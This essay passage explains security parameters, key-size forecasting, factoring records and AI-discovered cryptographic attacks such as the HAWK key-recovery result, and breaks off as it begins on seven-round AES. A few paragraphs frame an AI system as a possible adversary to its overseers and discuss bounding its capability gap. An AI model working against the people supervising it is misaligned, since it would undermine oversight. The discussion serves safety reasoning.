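# Why polynomial-time bounds and security parameters fail against growing AI capability

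## What does a security parameter promise, and against which attackers?

Cryptography provides ways to keep messages secret and prove where they came from, even when someone is trying to defeat them. Most modern cryptographic guarantees hold only against attackers with limited computing power. The defender sets the strength of a guarantee by choosing a whole number n, the security parameter, which is often the length of the secret key in bits. Raising n makes a scheme slightly slower to use but far slower to attack, and cryptographers have used that difference to keep ahead of faster computers.

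AI safety research has a similar problem. Some researchers treat an AI system as a possible adversary and ask what it could do if it worked against the people supervising it. Such a system differs from a codebreaker with a bigger machine because its own developers are deliberately making it more capable. How much of the cryptographic method still works against it depends on what the method guarantees, and stating that guarantee requires some definitions.

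### Secrecy with no limit on the attacker

Messages can sometimes be kept secret even from an enemy with unlimited time and manpower, the case Shannon (1949) considered in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*. He defined perfect secrecy as the condition that intercepting the encrypted text does not change the probability the enemy assigns to any possible message.

The one-time pad meets this condition. Sender and receiver share a string of random bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit wherever the matching key bit is 1. Suppose the enemy intercepts 1011. Trying all sixteen four-bit keys produces all sixteen four-bit messages, one from each key, and nothing in the intercepted text favours one over another, so a faster computer would not help the enemy identify the message.

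Shannon showed that perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages, and that a continuous stream of messages uses up key at least as fast as it arrives. A gigabyte of traffic therefore needs about a gigabyte of key, which must be delivered securely beforehand and never reused. But most users want a key of perhaps 128 bits to protect gigabytes.

Katz and Lindell explain in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that an encryption scheme with a short key can be safe only against attackers whose time is limited, and that even those attackers must have some small chance of winning. This is because two attacks work against every such scheme. An attacker who has seen a few messages together with their encryptions can try every key until one fits, which almost certainly succeeds in time proportional to the number of keys, so the scheme is safe only if the attacker lacks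 that much time. The attacker can also pick a single key at random and test it, which takes hardly any time and succeeds with a probability of one over the number of keys, so limiting the attacker's time can't reduce the chance of winning to zero.

### The attacker as an algorithm playing a game

A guarantee with these two concessions needs an exact definition of the attacker and of what counts as a win. Cryptographers model the attacker as an algorithm, called the adversary, that plays a game against the scheme. In Katz and Lindell's basic game for encryption, the adversary first chooses two messages of equal length. The person running the game generates a random key, picks one of the messages by a fair coin toss, encrypts it and gives the adversary the result. The adversary then guesses which message was encrypted.

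An adversary that ignores the encrypted text and guesses at random wins half the time. Its advantage is its probability of winning minus one half, so random guessing gives an advantage of zero and always winning gives an advantage of one half. Some writers double this figure so that it runs from zero to one. The test is strict because the adversary chooses both messages. Even someone who already knows that the message is either "yes" or "no" should be unable to tell which it is.

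The definition limits how long the adversary runs and what it can see, but not what method it uses. If the guarantee is true, it covers every algorithm within those limits, including those nobody has invented yet, so the defender does not have to foresee the attack. Anyone worried about a very capable AI system would surely want this property most. Getting it requires stating the limits, which cryptographers do in two different ways.

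### Polynomial time and negligible chances

One way to describe a cipher's security is by how an attacker's effort to find the key grows with the key's length. The mathematician John Nash (1955) proposed classifying ciphers this way when he wrote to the US National Security Agency. He wrote that the effort grows exponentially at best, and at worst probably as a small power of the length, such as its square or cube.

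Later cryptographers turned this into a definition. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if, for some fixed polynomial p, it always stops within p(n) steps at every security parameter n. An algorithm that takes 50n³ steps qualifies, but one that takes 2ⁿ steps does not. The standard adversary is also probabilistic, meaning it can make random choices. It may take many more steps than the honest users. If they take n² steps, an adversary that takes n¹⁰ still counts as polynomial-time, and the guarantee has to hold against it.

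The small chance of winning is defined in the same way. A function f is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, there is a number N such that f(n) < 1/p(n) for all n > N. Such a function eventually drops below one over any fixed power of n and stays there. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n² is not, because it never drops below 1/n³ even though it tends to zero. *A note on negligible functions* (Bellare, 1997) describes the informal idea as a success probability "too small to matter".

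The two definitions work well together because a polynomial multiplied by a negligible function is still negligible. An adversary that repeats its attack a polynomial number of times therefore still has only a negligible chance of succeeding even once. Cryptographers chose these definitions largely for this kind of convenience. Katz and Lindell concede that both choices are to some extent arbitrary. An algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, for example, counts as efficient even though nobody could ever run it.

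The usual guarantee is now that the honest users' algorithms run in time polynomial in n and that every probabilistic polynomial-time adversary has at most a negligible advantage in the game.

### What a longer key buys

Suppose a scheme has security parameter n, honest users need n² steps, and the best attack needs 2ⁿ. These figures are artificial, but they show how the parameter works. The table gives the computation required at three values of n, with attack times for a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second and for one a thousand times faster.

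| n | Honest steps | Attack steps | Attack at 10¹⁵ steps a second | Attack at 10¹⁸ steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6,400 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 38 years | 14 days |
| 90 | 8,100 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 39,000 years | 39 years |
| 128 | 16,384 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ years | 1.1 × 10¹³ years |

Raising n from 80 to 128 multiplies the honest users' work by about 2.6 and the attacker's by 2⁴⁸, or roughly 280 trillion. At n = 80, the thousandfold faster machine cuts the attack time from 38 years to a fortnight. Adding ten bits offsets that speed-up, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, and increases the honest users' work by about 27 per cent. In general, the defender needs log₂ s extra bits to offset an attacker who becomes s times faster, so a millionfold speed-up requires twenty.

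Faster computers can leave the attacker worse off. In an example from Katz and Lindell, honest users run for 10⁶ · n² cycles, and an adversary that runs for 10⁸ · n⁴ cycles breaks the scheme with probability at most 2^(−n/2). At n = 80, on two-gigahertz machines, honest use takes 3.2 seconds, and an attack of about three weeks succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁰. If everyone then buys eight-gigahertz machines, the honest users can double n to 160 and still wait only 3.2 seconds, but the adversary must run for more than thirteen weeks and succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁸⁰. The example assumes that the honest users also get the faster machines and use them to increase n.

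Mike Rosulek, in LibreTexts' *What Qualifies as a "Computationally Infeasible" Attack?*, estimated the cost of large computations at the cloud-computing rates of October 2018. A computation of 2⁵⁰ processor cycles cost about as much as a cup of coffee. One of 2⁷⁵ cycles cost $130 million, the budget of a Harry Potter film, and one of 2⁹² cycles cost $20 trillion, about the annual output of the United States. For 2¹²⁸ cycles he gave no dollar figure and described the computation as a billion human civilisations' worth of effort. These estimates use retail prices for general-purpose hardware, and he adds that a government could build special machines and do the same computations for much less.

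Cryptographers measure a scheme's strength in bits of security, the base-2 logarithm of the number of operations that the best known attack needs. A scheme that takes 2¹²⁸ operations to break has 128 bits of security. The number of bits of security can be well below the length of the key. Many schemes can be broken in a number of operations equal to the square root of the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key in such a scheme gives only 64 bits of security. Researchers carried out an attack of about that size in 2017, when they broke SHA-1, a widely used function for computing short fingerprints of files, by finding two inputs with the same fingerprint. The attack took about 2⁶³ evaluations of the function, and Rosulek quotes a press estimate that put its cost at $110,000 on machines rented at off-peak prices.

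Bits of security measure resistance only to known attacks, so when someone finds a better attack, the figure drops immediately, even for keys already in use.

### Why the asymptotic guarantee is silent about any one key

The guarantee in terms of polynomial time and negligible advantage is asymptotic, meaning that it describes security as n grows. It implies nothing about n = 128 or any other particular value, because the bound in the definition of negligible has to hold only for n greater than some N. The definition puts no upper limit on N, which may differ for each adversary. A scheme that is trivial to break at every key length up to a million bits, and impossible to break beyond that, would satisfy the definition.

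Katz and Lindell give a less extreme example, in which an adversary that runs for n³ minutes breaks a scheme with probability 2⁴⁰ · 2⁻ⁿ. That function is negligible, so the attack is consistent with asymptotic security at every value of n, but of the three values considered here, only n = 500 makes the scheme worth using. At n = 40, the adversary succeeds with certainty after about six weeks. At n = 50, it needs three months and succeeds about once in a thousand tries, which many users would find unacceptable. At n = 500, it runs for more than two centuries and succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁶⁰.

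Concrete security supplies the numbers that asymptotic security leaves out. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if every adversary running for time at most t succeeds with probability at most ε. Katz and Lindell give the example of a scheme that no adversary using 2⁸⁰ processor cycles can break with probability better than 2⁻⁶⁰. A bank needs this kind of statement, and anyone who deploys an asymptotically secure scheme has to work one out eventually, because they have to choose a value for n.

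Concrete claims have weaknesses too. A 60-bit key would take about nine years to break on a four-gigahertz desktop processor and about a minute on the fastest supercomputer at the time of Katz and Lindell's calculation, so a claim about "years" means little unless it specifies the machine. A claim about five years of attack implies nothing about ten. It also leaves open whether the estimate allows for the next decade's computers or for software written specially for the attack. Counting operations instead of years removes some of this vagueness, but the defender still has to decide how many operations a real attacker can perform.

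### What the proofs rest on

Nobody has proved that attackers must fail against any of the short-key schemes in use, though the phrase "provably secure" suggests otherwise. Damgård, in *A "proof-reading" of some issues in cryptography*, prefers the term "security reduction". A security reduction shows how to turn any efficient algorithm that breaks the scheme into an efficient algorithm for some mathematical problem, for example one tied to factoring large numbers. If the problem is hard, the scheme is safe. Cryptographers do not know how to prove that any concrete problem is hard in the sense they need, so they rely on a hardness assumption. They believe it because capable people have attacked the problem for a long time and failed. Nash likewise only conjectured, in 1955, that for almost all sufficiently complex ciphers the effort of finding the key grows exponentially with its length.

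The reduction also affects how long the key must be. If breaking the scheme in time T yields a solution to the problem in time about T, the scheme is about as hard to break as the problem is to solve. Some reductions only yield a solution in time T². If the problem takes 2⁸⁰ operations, such a reduction only proves that an attack on the scheme takes at least 2⁴⁰, which a laptop can manage. For the proof to guarantee 2⁸⁰, the designer has to choose a key so long that the underlying problem takes 2¹⁶⁰. Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, warn that a correct proof with such a large gap can guarantee nothing at practical sizes. Damgård accepts the point about sizes but thinks that even a loose reduction is worth having, because it rules out attacks that bypass the hard problem, which in his experience are what design errors usually lead to.

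A security proof rules out attacks only within its model, meaning its description of the scheme and of what the attacker can see and do. Koblitz and Menezes give an example from Bluetooth, in which two devices agree on a secret key by exchanging points on a mathematical curve, each with two coordinates. In 2009 Lindell published a proof that this procedure was secure, but the proof treated each point as a single indivisible object, whereas real devices checked only the first coordinate. Nine years later Biham and Neumann showed that an attacker sitting between the devices could alter the second coordinate unnoticed, and that both devices would then settle on a key of zero one time in four. The attack needed no unusual computing power and did not involve solving a hard problem, so a larger security parameter would not have prevented it.

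### Absolute and relative bounds

All these guarantees except the one-time pad's place an absolute bound on the attacker, meaning a limit stated without reference to the defender's ability. Examples are "at most 2⁸⁰ operations" and "any polynomial-time algorithm". A relative bound states the limit as a ratio or a gap. For example, the attacker might have at most a thousand times the defender's computing power, or be at most a given amount better than the defender at some task. Cryptographers have mostly been able to work with absolute bounds because computing power is measured in units that mean the same thing for both sides, and outsiders can estimate how much of it anyone could buy.

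For AI systems, the corresponding defender is the overseer, which is the person, weaker model or procedure that checks what a system does. The capability gap is the difference in ability between the system and its overseer on some stated measure. An absolute bound would set a fixed limit on what the system can do, regardless of its overseer. A relative bound would limit the capability gap, so it could still hold as the system improved if the overseer kept up.

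In cryptography, attackers improve independently of the defender, who responds by lengthening the key. An AI developer needs some limit on what the system could do against its overseers, but is also working to raise that limit, since a more able system is the product. Some of the increase comes from running more computation, which is the kind of growth a longer key was meant to handle. But the system may also find better attacks than the defender counted on, or improve at many things at once in ways nobody knows how to measure in operations. It is far from obvious that any number plays the role of n against those improvements. If none does, the developer has to fall back on a relative bound or look for checks that, like the one-time pad, need no bound on the attacker's ability. Computer scientists know of some such checks, which hold against a prover of any ability.

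## How do key sizes keep ahead of faster computers?

An attacker can copy an encrypted document today and wait thirty years for better machines before trying to read it. The owner can't lengthen the key on that copy, so choosing a key length means forecasting what attackers will be able to do decades later. Cryptographers have made such forecasts since the 1970s, and enough of the forecast dates have passed to show which kinds of progress the forecasts handle well.

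### Converting growth into bits

Raw computing power is the easiest case, since each doubling offsets one bit of key length. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the attacker gains two-thirds of a bit a year.

The computation used for AI has grown much faster than that. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. An attacker whose resources grew at that rate would use up about 2.3 bits of security a year (log₂ 5). This is a harsh assumption, because the growth comes from buying more chips as well as from better chips, and no buyer can keep multiplying its spending indefinitely.

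Suppose an attacker can already carry out 2⁹⁰ operations, which is about 10²⁷. If that capacity doubles every 18 months, the attacker reaches 2¹²⁸ operations after 57 years and 2²⁵⁶ after 249. If it grows fivefold every year, the attacker reaches them after 16 and 71 years. Sixteen years is uncomfortably soon, but a longer key solves the problem with little extra computation. The Advanced Encryption Standard, the most widely used cipher, scrambles each block of data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so honest users do about 40 per cent more work with the longer key. A document that must stay secret for thirty years against the faster-growing attacker needs about 70 bits on top of the 90, or 160 in total, which is well within a 256-bit key.

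Growth in computation alone therefore does not defeat the method, even at the pace AI developers have set. But growth can be converted into bits only if it is measured in operations. Researchers also publish doubling times for the length of task an AI system can finish, and these can't be converted into bits.

### A schedule with its assumptions written down

In their 2001 journal article *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul complained that advice on key lengths was scattered through the literature and often rested on assumptions that readers could not identify. They proposed a formula that made every assumption explicit, so that readers could change any they disagreed with.

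Their starting point is the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that the US government adopted in 1977. They assume that DES gave adequate commercial security in 1982, and they put the cost of breaking it at half a million MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is a year's work by a VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s. From there they let the attacker improve in three ways:

- The computing power and memory that a dollar buys double every 18 months.
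- The attacker's budget doubles every ten years.
- Better mathematics halves the work of breaking RSA every 18 months. For ordinary ciphers they assume no such progress.

RSA is a public-key system, in which anyone may know the public key, which encrypts, but only the owner knows the private key, which decrypts. The public key contains a large number, the modulus, which is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who factors the modulus can compute the private key. The length of an RSA key is the length of its modulus.

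For an ordinary cipher in year y, the first two rates give a minimum key length of 56 + (y − 1982) × (2/3 + 1/10) bits, rounded up, which is 70 bits for 2000 and 90 bits for 2026. The RSA minimum also depends on the third rate, and is 952 bits for 2000 and 2,236 bits for 2026.

These RSA figures have held up. The longest RSA challenge number that anyone had publicly factored by December 2026 has 896 bits, so even the minimum for 2000 has lasted 26 years past its date. Lenstra and Verheul built in some of that margin deliberately. They systematically underestimated the effort an attack needs, and they refused to treat published records as the state of the art because they thought unpublished work was probably many years ahead. We therefore can't tell from public records exactly how much of the margin remains.

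They also acknowledged that the formula leaves out sudden breakthroughs and quantum computers. A single new idea could greatly weaken or completely break a popular system, as happened in the 1980s to a family of systems built on the knapsack problem. They considered only systems for which they thought this was unlikely. A large enough quantum computer, if someone built one, would break RSA at any practical key length.

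### Strength levels and retirement dates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses fixed levels instead of a formula for each year. Its key-management guide, SP 800-57, sets the levels at 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits of security and lists the key sizes that reach each one. An older level of 80 bits is no longer acceptable for protecting new data.

| Bits of security | RSA key | Elliptic-curve key | Work per RSA private-key operation, relative to 1,024 bits |
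|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,024 | 160 | 1 |
| 112 | 2,048 | 224 | 8 |
| 128 | 3,072 | 256 | 27 |
| 192 | 7,680 | 384 | 422 |
| 256 | 15,360 | 512 | 3,375 |

The last column assumes standard arithmetic, in which the work grows with the cube of the key length. Elliptic-curve systems rest on a different problem. The best known attack on them takes about as many steps as the square root of the number of possible keys, so the key needs to be only twice as long as the security level.

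NIST has changed the dates over time. The 2005 edition of its guide allowed the 80-bit level until the end of 2010. NIST then gave users who accepted the risk three more years, because too many systems had not changed over. Revision 5, from 2020, allows the 112-bit level through 2030 and requires at least 128 bits for new protection after that. Encryption Consulting's *What Is Key Management and Why Does It Matter?* still described Revision 5 as current in 2026. In a draft of the next revision, Barker and Barker (2025) remove the dates and refer readers to SP 800-131A, NIST's separate document on transitions, which can change without a new edition of the guide.

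NIST's draft transition report of November 2024, IR 8547, proposed to discourage versions of RSA and elliptic curves with 112-bit security after 2030 and to forbid both systems at every key length after 2035. NIST plans to replace them because longer keys cannot practically offset attacks by quantum computers, which Lenstra and Verheul left out.

National agencies also disagree about how much margin to keep in the near term. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists their schedules side by side. NIST accepts 2,048-bit RSA until 2030, while the German agency, the BSI, already asks for 3,000 bits in its schedule for 2023 to 2026. The French agency, ANSSI, also accepts 2,048-bit RSA until 2030 but asks for 128-bit keys in symmetric ciphers, even though NIST rates RSA of that size at 112 bits of security.

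### Why RSA keys grow so much faster than their strength

Raising RSA's security from 80 to 256 bits, a factor of 3.2, requires a key 15 times as long. The key length has to grow faster than the security level because of the number field sieve, which John Pollard invented in 1988 and which is the fastest published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers.

It belongs to a family of methods that look for two different numbers whose squares leave the same remainder on division by N, the number to factor. Take N = 1,649. The square of 41 leaves remainder 32, and the square of 43 leaves remainder 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, which is 80². Multiplying 41 by 43 gives 1,763, which leaves remainder 114. So 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and 1,649 divides their difference, which is (114 − 80) × (114 + 80), or 34 × 194. The largest number that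 divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives the factorization 1,649 = 17 × 97.

Nearly all the work of factoring a number with hundreds of digits is finding enough remainders that factor entirely into small primes, a search called sieving. The program then solves an enormous system of linear equations to find a set of these remainders whose product is a square. The number field sieve is fast because it uses algebraic expressions that keep the numbers it tests small, and smaller numbers are more likely to factor entirely into small primes.

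Mathematicians describe the running time of such methods in L-notation:

L_N[u, v] = exp( (v + o(1)) · (ln N)^u · (ln ln N)^(1−u) )

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as N grows. The number u sets how the work grows with the length of N. At u = 1, the work grows exponentially with the length, as it does for an attacker trying every key. At u = 0, it grows as a fixed power of the length, so the method runs in polynomial time. The number field sieve has u = 1/3 and v ≈ 1.923, based on heuristic arguments rather than a proof. The earlier quadratic sieve has u = 1/2 and v = 1.

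With u = 1/3, the bits of security grow roughly with the cube root of the key length, and the second logarithm makes them grow slightly faster. The cube root alone would require a key eight times as long to double the security level, but the second logarithm reduces that to around five or six times. The formula alone doesn't give the security of a particular key, because nobody knows the o(1) term at practical sizes. If one drops that term and scales the formula so that a 1,024-bit key has 80 bits of security, it gives 110 bits for a 2,048-bit key, 132 for 3,072 and 263 for 15,360, close to NIST's rounded levels.

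A polynomial-time factoring method could leave existing keys secure but make lengthening them much less worthwhile. ilSoftware.it describes a hypothetical method whose number of steps is the tenth power of the key length. Against a 2,048-bit key, it needs about 1.3 × 10³³ operations, which would take 41 million years on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ a second. That is no faster in practice than the number field sieve. But moving to a 15,360-bit key would raise the number of operations only to about 2¹³⁹, compared with the 2²⁵⁶ in NIST's table. Each doubling of the key length would add only ten bits of security while multiplying honest users' work by eight.

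### Three forecasts that failed

In August 1977, the inventors of RSA challenged readers of *Scientific American* to decrypt a message encrypted with a 129-digit modulus, later called RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. About 600 volunteers factored RSA-129 in April 1994, after some six months of work on about 1,600 machines.

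Faster computers explain little of that miss, because the 1977 estimate already assumed a machine that could multiply numbers of this size a billion times a second, far faster than the volunteers' machines. The estimate seems to have rested on a slow factoring method. The inventors' February 1978 paper gave a running-time formula for a much faster method by Richard Schroeppel. For RSA-129, the formula gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, which at a million steps a second would take one machine about 19,000 years, or 1,600 machines about twelve years. The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981. A better algorithm therefore accounts for most of the miss, and part of the improvement was available within months of the estimate.

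DES, by contrast, failed because its keys could be found by trying them one after another. According to Lenstra and Verheul, no published attack is substantially faster than that. The US government reaffirmed the standard in 1993 for another five years. In 1997 volunteers on the internet found a DES key in about four months, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, built a machine that could find one in days.

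Lenstra and Verheul collected the price of such machines over two decades. A design from 1977, as later corrected, would have cost $50 million in 1980 and needed two days for each key. Michael Wiener's detailed design of 1993 would have cost $1 million and needed three and a half hours. The machine built in 1998 cost $130,000 and needed 112 hours. Price multiplied by time per key fell about 165-fold between 1980 and 1998, whereas a doubling of computing power per dollar every 18 months would have cut it 4,096-fold. The comparison is rough because only the last machine was built, and Wiener's design would have been four times more cost-effective. But hardware clearly did not improve faster than expected. The price of breaking a key fell from a government's budget to a charity's because the key was short to begin with, and a few dozen more bits would have prevented this.

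The third forecast was for a puzzle called LCS35, which Rivest set in 1999 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. He meant it to last about 35 years, until 2034. The solver had to start with the number 2, square it and take the remainder after dividing by a 2,048-bit number, then repeat this with each result nearly 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so buying more computers would not speed up the solution.

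Rivest started from 3,000 squarings a second and assumed that chips would become 13 times faster by 2012 and another five times faster by 2034. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019, fifteen years early, after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. His computer averaged about 720,000 squarings a second, 240 times the starting speed and more than three times what Rivest had expected for 2034. A second team, using specially programmed chips, was then close to finishing the same computation in about two months.

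Rivest expected clock speeds of about 10 gigahertz by 2012, but desktop chips stalled at around 4. Further speed gains came from processors that do more arithmetic in each clock cycle and from better software for multiplying large numbers. A forecaster who tracked only clock speed would have concluded that the puzzle would stay safe for longer than planned.

### What moved the factoring record

Each of these attackers benefited from some mixture of hardware, money and algorithms, which the RSA challenge numbers let us examine more closely. The numbers' names are confusing because some give the length in decimal digits and others in bits. Cryptographers still use factorizations of such numbers to set key sizes, and Nadia Heninger, a member of the team that factored RSA-250, calls regular records "necessary to update cryptographic security parameters" in *New record set for cryptographic challenge*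 (2020).

| Date | Number | Bits | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | RSA-129 | 426 | about 5,000 MIPS-years |
| August 1999 | RSA-155 | 512 | about 8,000 MIPS-years |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 768 | about 2,000 core-years |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 829 | about 2,700 core-years |
| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 862 | about 4,900 GPU-days |
| September 2026 | RSA-896 | 896 | up to 2,048 GPUs |

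A core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. A GPU is a graphics chip that performs many simple calculations at once, and a GPU-day is the work one GPU does in a day.

MIPS-years count work regardless of the machine, so comparing the MIPS-years needed to factor RSA-129 and RSA-155 isolates the effect of a better algorithm. RSA-155 should have taken about a hundred times as much work by the quadratic sieve's formula. It took only 1.6 times as much because the team had switched to the number field sieve, which cut the work by a factor of around sixty at this size.

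In an experiment from July 2026, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs the older quadratic sieve entirely on graphics chips, factored the 512-bit number RSA-155 in about 700 GPU-hours. That would cost about $2,500 at the prices of the RSA-260 computation. A 512-bit key would therefore be cheap to break now even if nobody had invented the number field sieve.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260 on 3 September 2026. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, recorded the larger of the two primes in a public catalogue the next day. Cook's *New RSA number factored* printed both, so anyone can check the claim by multiplying them. Lu also published a full technical account. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he used the number field sieve and existing open-source software,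 and moved the heavy stages to graphics chips (GPUs) with help from AI coding agents. Choosing the polynomials took 643 GPU-days, sieving took 3,813, and solving the linear equations took 467. The main computation lasted about two weeks, and Lu estimated that it cost roughly $414,000.

Lu's factorization of RSA-260 used no new mathematics. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped to factor RSA-250, told Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that he expected RSA-260 to take about three times as much computation as RSA-250. That implies about 8,100 core-years with the 2020 methods, or some $2.8 million at an assumed four cents per core-hour. Lu paid about a seventh of that. He estimates that he cut the cost of sieving tenfold compared with the best earlier public work. New chips and better code both contributed, but it is hard to separate their effects.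 A tenfold reduction over six and a half years is equivalent to 3.3 bits, or half a bit a year, which is somewhat less than Lenstra and Verheul allowed for hardware alone.

The factorization of RSA-896 followed the same month. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People,” Germany* (2026) credits it to Steve Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, with help from the company's Claude model. Lu's account is a firmer basis for judging how much computation factoring takes, because it breaks the work down by stage.

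A 2,048-bit key is still far too expensive to factor. Cook estimates that it would take about 10¹⁰ times as much effort as RSA-260, or about four quadrillion dollars at Lu's prices. Rumours in late November 2026 that an AI laboratory had broken RSA-2048 proved unfounded, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reported that the research behind them did not concern RSA. A 1,024-bit key is much easier to factor, and NIST was right to retire keys of that size when it did. Xakep's *Новая атака снижает стойкость RSA и не требует факторизации* (2026) gives an estimate of 500,000 to 1,000,000 core-years for factoring one, which would cost between $175 million and $350 million at four cents per core-hour. If savings like Lu's carried over to the larger problem, the cost would fall to a few tens of millions.

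A thousandfold increase in hardware performance or in the attacker's budget removes ten bits of security from any RSA key, whether it is 1,024 or 15,360 bits long, so the defender can work out in advance how much margin to add. Better algorithms can remove more bits from longer keys. Ignoring the o(1) terms, the switch from the quadratic sieve to the number field sieve removes about 12 bits from a 1,024-bit key, 30 from a 2,048-bit key and more than 180 from a 15,360-bit key.

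A result from September 2026 followed the same pattern. Researchers in San Diego and Nancy found a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the modulus, if the attacker can first get the key's owner to process a vast number of chosen values with no protective formatting. Their attack on a 1,024-bit key took about 1,380 core-years and used code they wrote by hand, in a year when AI systems were also finding attacks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attack reduces the security of keys that meet this condition from 80 bits to 65 for 1,024-bit keys, from 112 to 90 for 2,048-bit keys, and from 144 to 119 for 4,096-bit keys. An owner who had quadrupled the key length from 1,024 bits as a precaution therefore lost 25 bits of security instead of 15. The longer key is still far stronger, but its owner could not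 have predicted the loss from any estimate of future computing power.

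## What changes when an AI system finds a better attack?

Schedules for key sizes work poorly against new algorithms because nobody can predict when one will be found. Until recently, a small number of specialists found all of them. In the second half of 2026, AI companies announced several attacks that their models had found. One led the designers of a promising signature scheme to withdraw it the next day, while others improved on long-standing theoretical results without making any key in use easier to break. Judging what a defender loses in each case requires knowing both how the work needed for the attack grows with key size and how much work it takes at the key sizes used in practice.

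### A hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a private key signs messages and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. Its designers meant it to resist quantum computers, and NIST was considering it as a future standard. In May 2026 it became the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates in the third round of NIST's competition, according to The Hacker News (2026).

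A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions. A basis is a set of arrows whose whole-number combinations reach every point of the grid. HAWK uses the simplest grid, the points with whole-number coordinates. The owner keeps a basis of short arrows secret and publishes only a table of the arrows' lengths and the angles between them. An attacker who finds any short basis that fits the table can forge the owner's signature. The known methods for finding short arrows take time that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

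In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles proved that an attacker could roughly halve the number of dimensions by finding an extra symmetry, meaning a non-obvious way of moving the grid onto itself. They knew of no such symmetry for HAWK, but Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, found one. HAWK builds its coordinates from a number ζ whose powers lie evenly spaced around a circle, and replacing every ζ with −ζ leaves the arithmetic intact. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) uses this swap to construct the symmetry. The attacker then only has to find shortest arrows in n/2 + 1 dimensions. For HAWK-512 that is 257 dimensions, whereas the original grid has 1,024.

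The attack saves more work on longer keys. In the cost model HAWK's designers used, the work needed to recover a HAWK-512 key fell from 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸, a loss of 42 bits of security. For HAWK-1024 it fell from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², a loss of 106 bits. If computing power doubled every 18 months, faster hardware alone would take 63 years to give an attacker 42 bits and 159 years to give 106. Even if computing power grew fivefold a year, as AI training computation has, it would take 18 and 46 years.

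Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the model found, developed and verified the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, and one made the decisive idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible.

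The result was easy to check because the attack can be run in practice. HAWK's designers had published a deliberately weak version, HAWK-256, as a target. Anthropic's code recovers a HAWK-256 key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, then signs a message with it and confirms that NIST's software accepts the signature. Anthropic says the attack reduces the work of breaking HAWK-256 from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), these figures do not appear in the attack paper's table, which implies a loss of 22 or 24 bits of security, depending on the measure, instead of 26.

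Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they helped verify it. They withdrew HAWK from NIST's process on 29 July, the day after publication, as *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families* (2026) also records.

The attack still takes exponential time, so the designers could have restored the lost security by doubling HAWK's parameters, which would lengthen its keys. But HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the designers judged that the larger version could not compete with other candidates. Increasing a security parameter can therefore make up for an unforeseen attack of this kind, provided that someone discovers the weakness before an attacker exploits it and the longer key is still practical for users.

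It is less clear how much the attack depended on the AI system. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close, and van Gent thinks in retrospect that only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. An anonymous preprint of 17 July had also described a weaker attack by a different route, which Hengyi Luo later said OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had produced with minimal guidance. Cryptographers would probably have found the weakness before long, but a non-specialist with $100,000 found it first, and defenders had relied on such work requiring rare expertise.

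### Seven rounds of AES

On the same day, Anthropic published a second result from the same model, an attack on a version of the 128-bit Advanced Encryption Standard (AES-128) cut from ten rounds to seven. Cryptographers regularly attack shortened ciphers to measure the full cipher's security margin.

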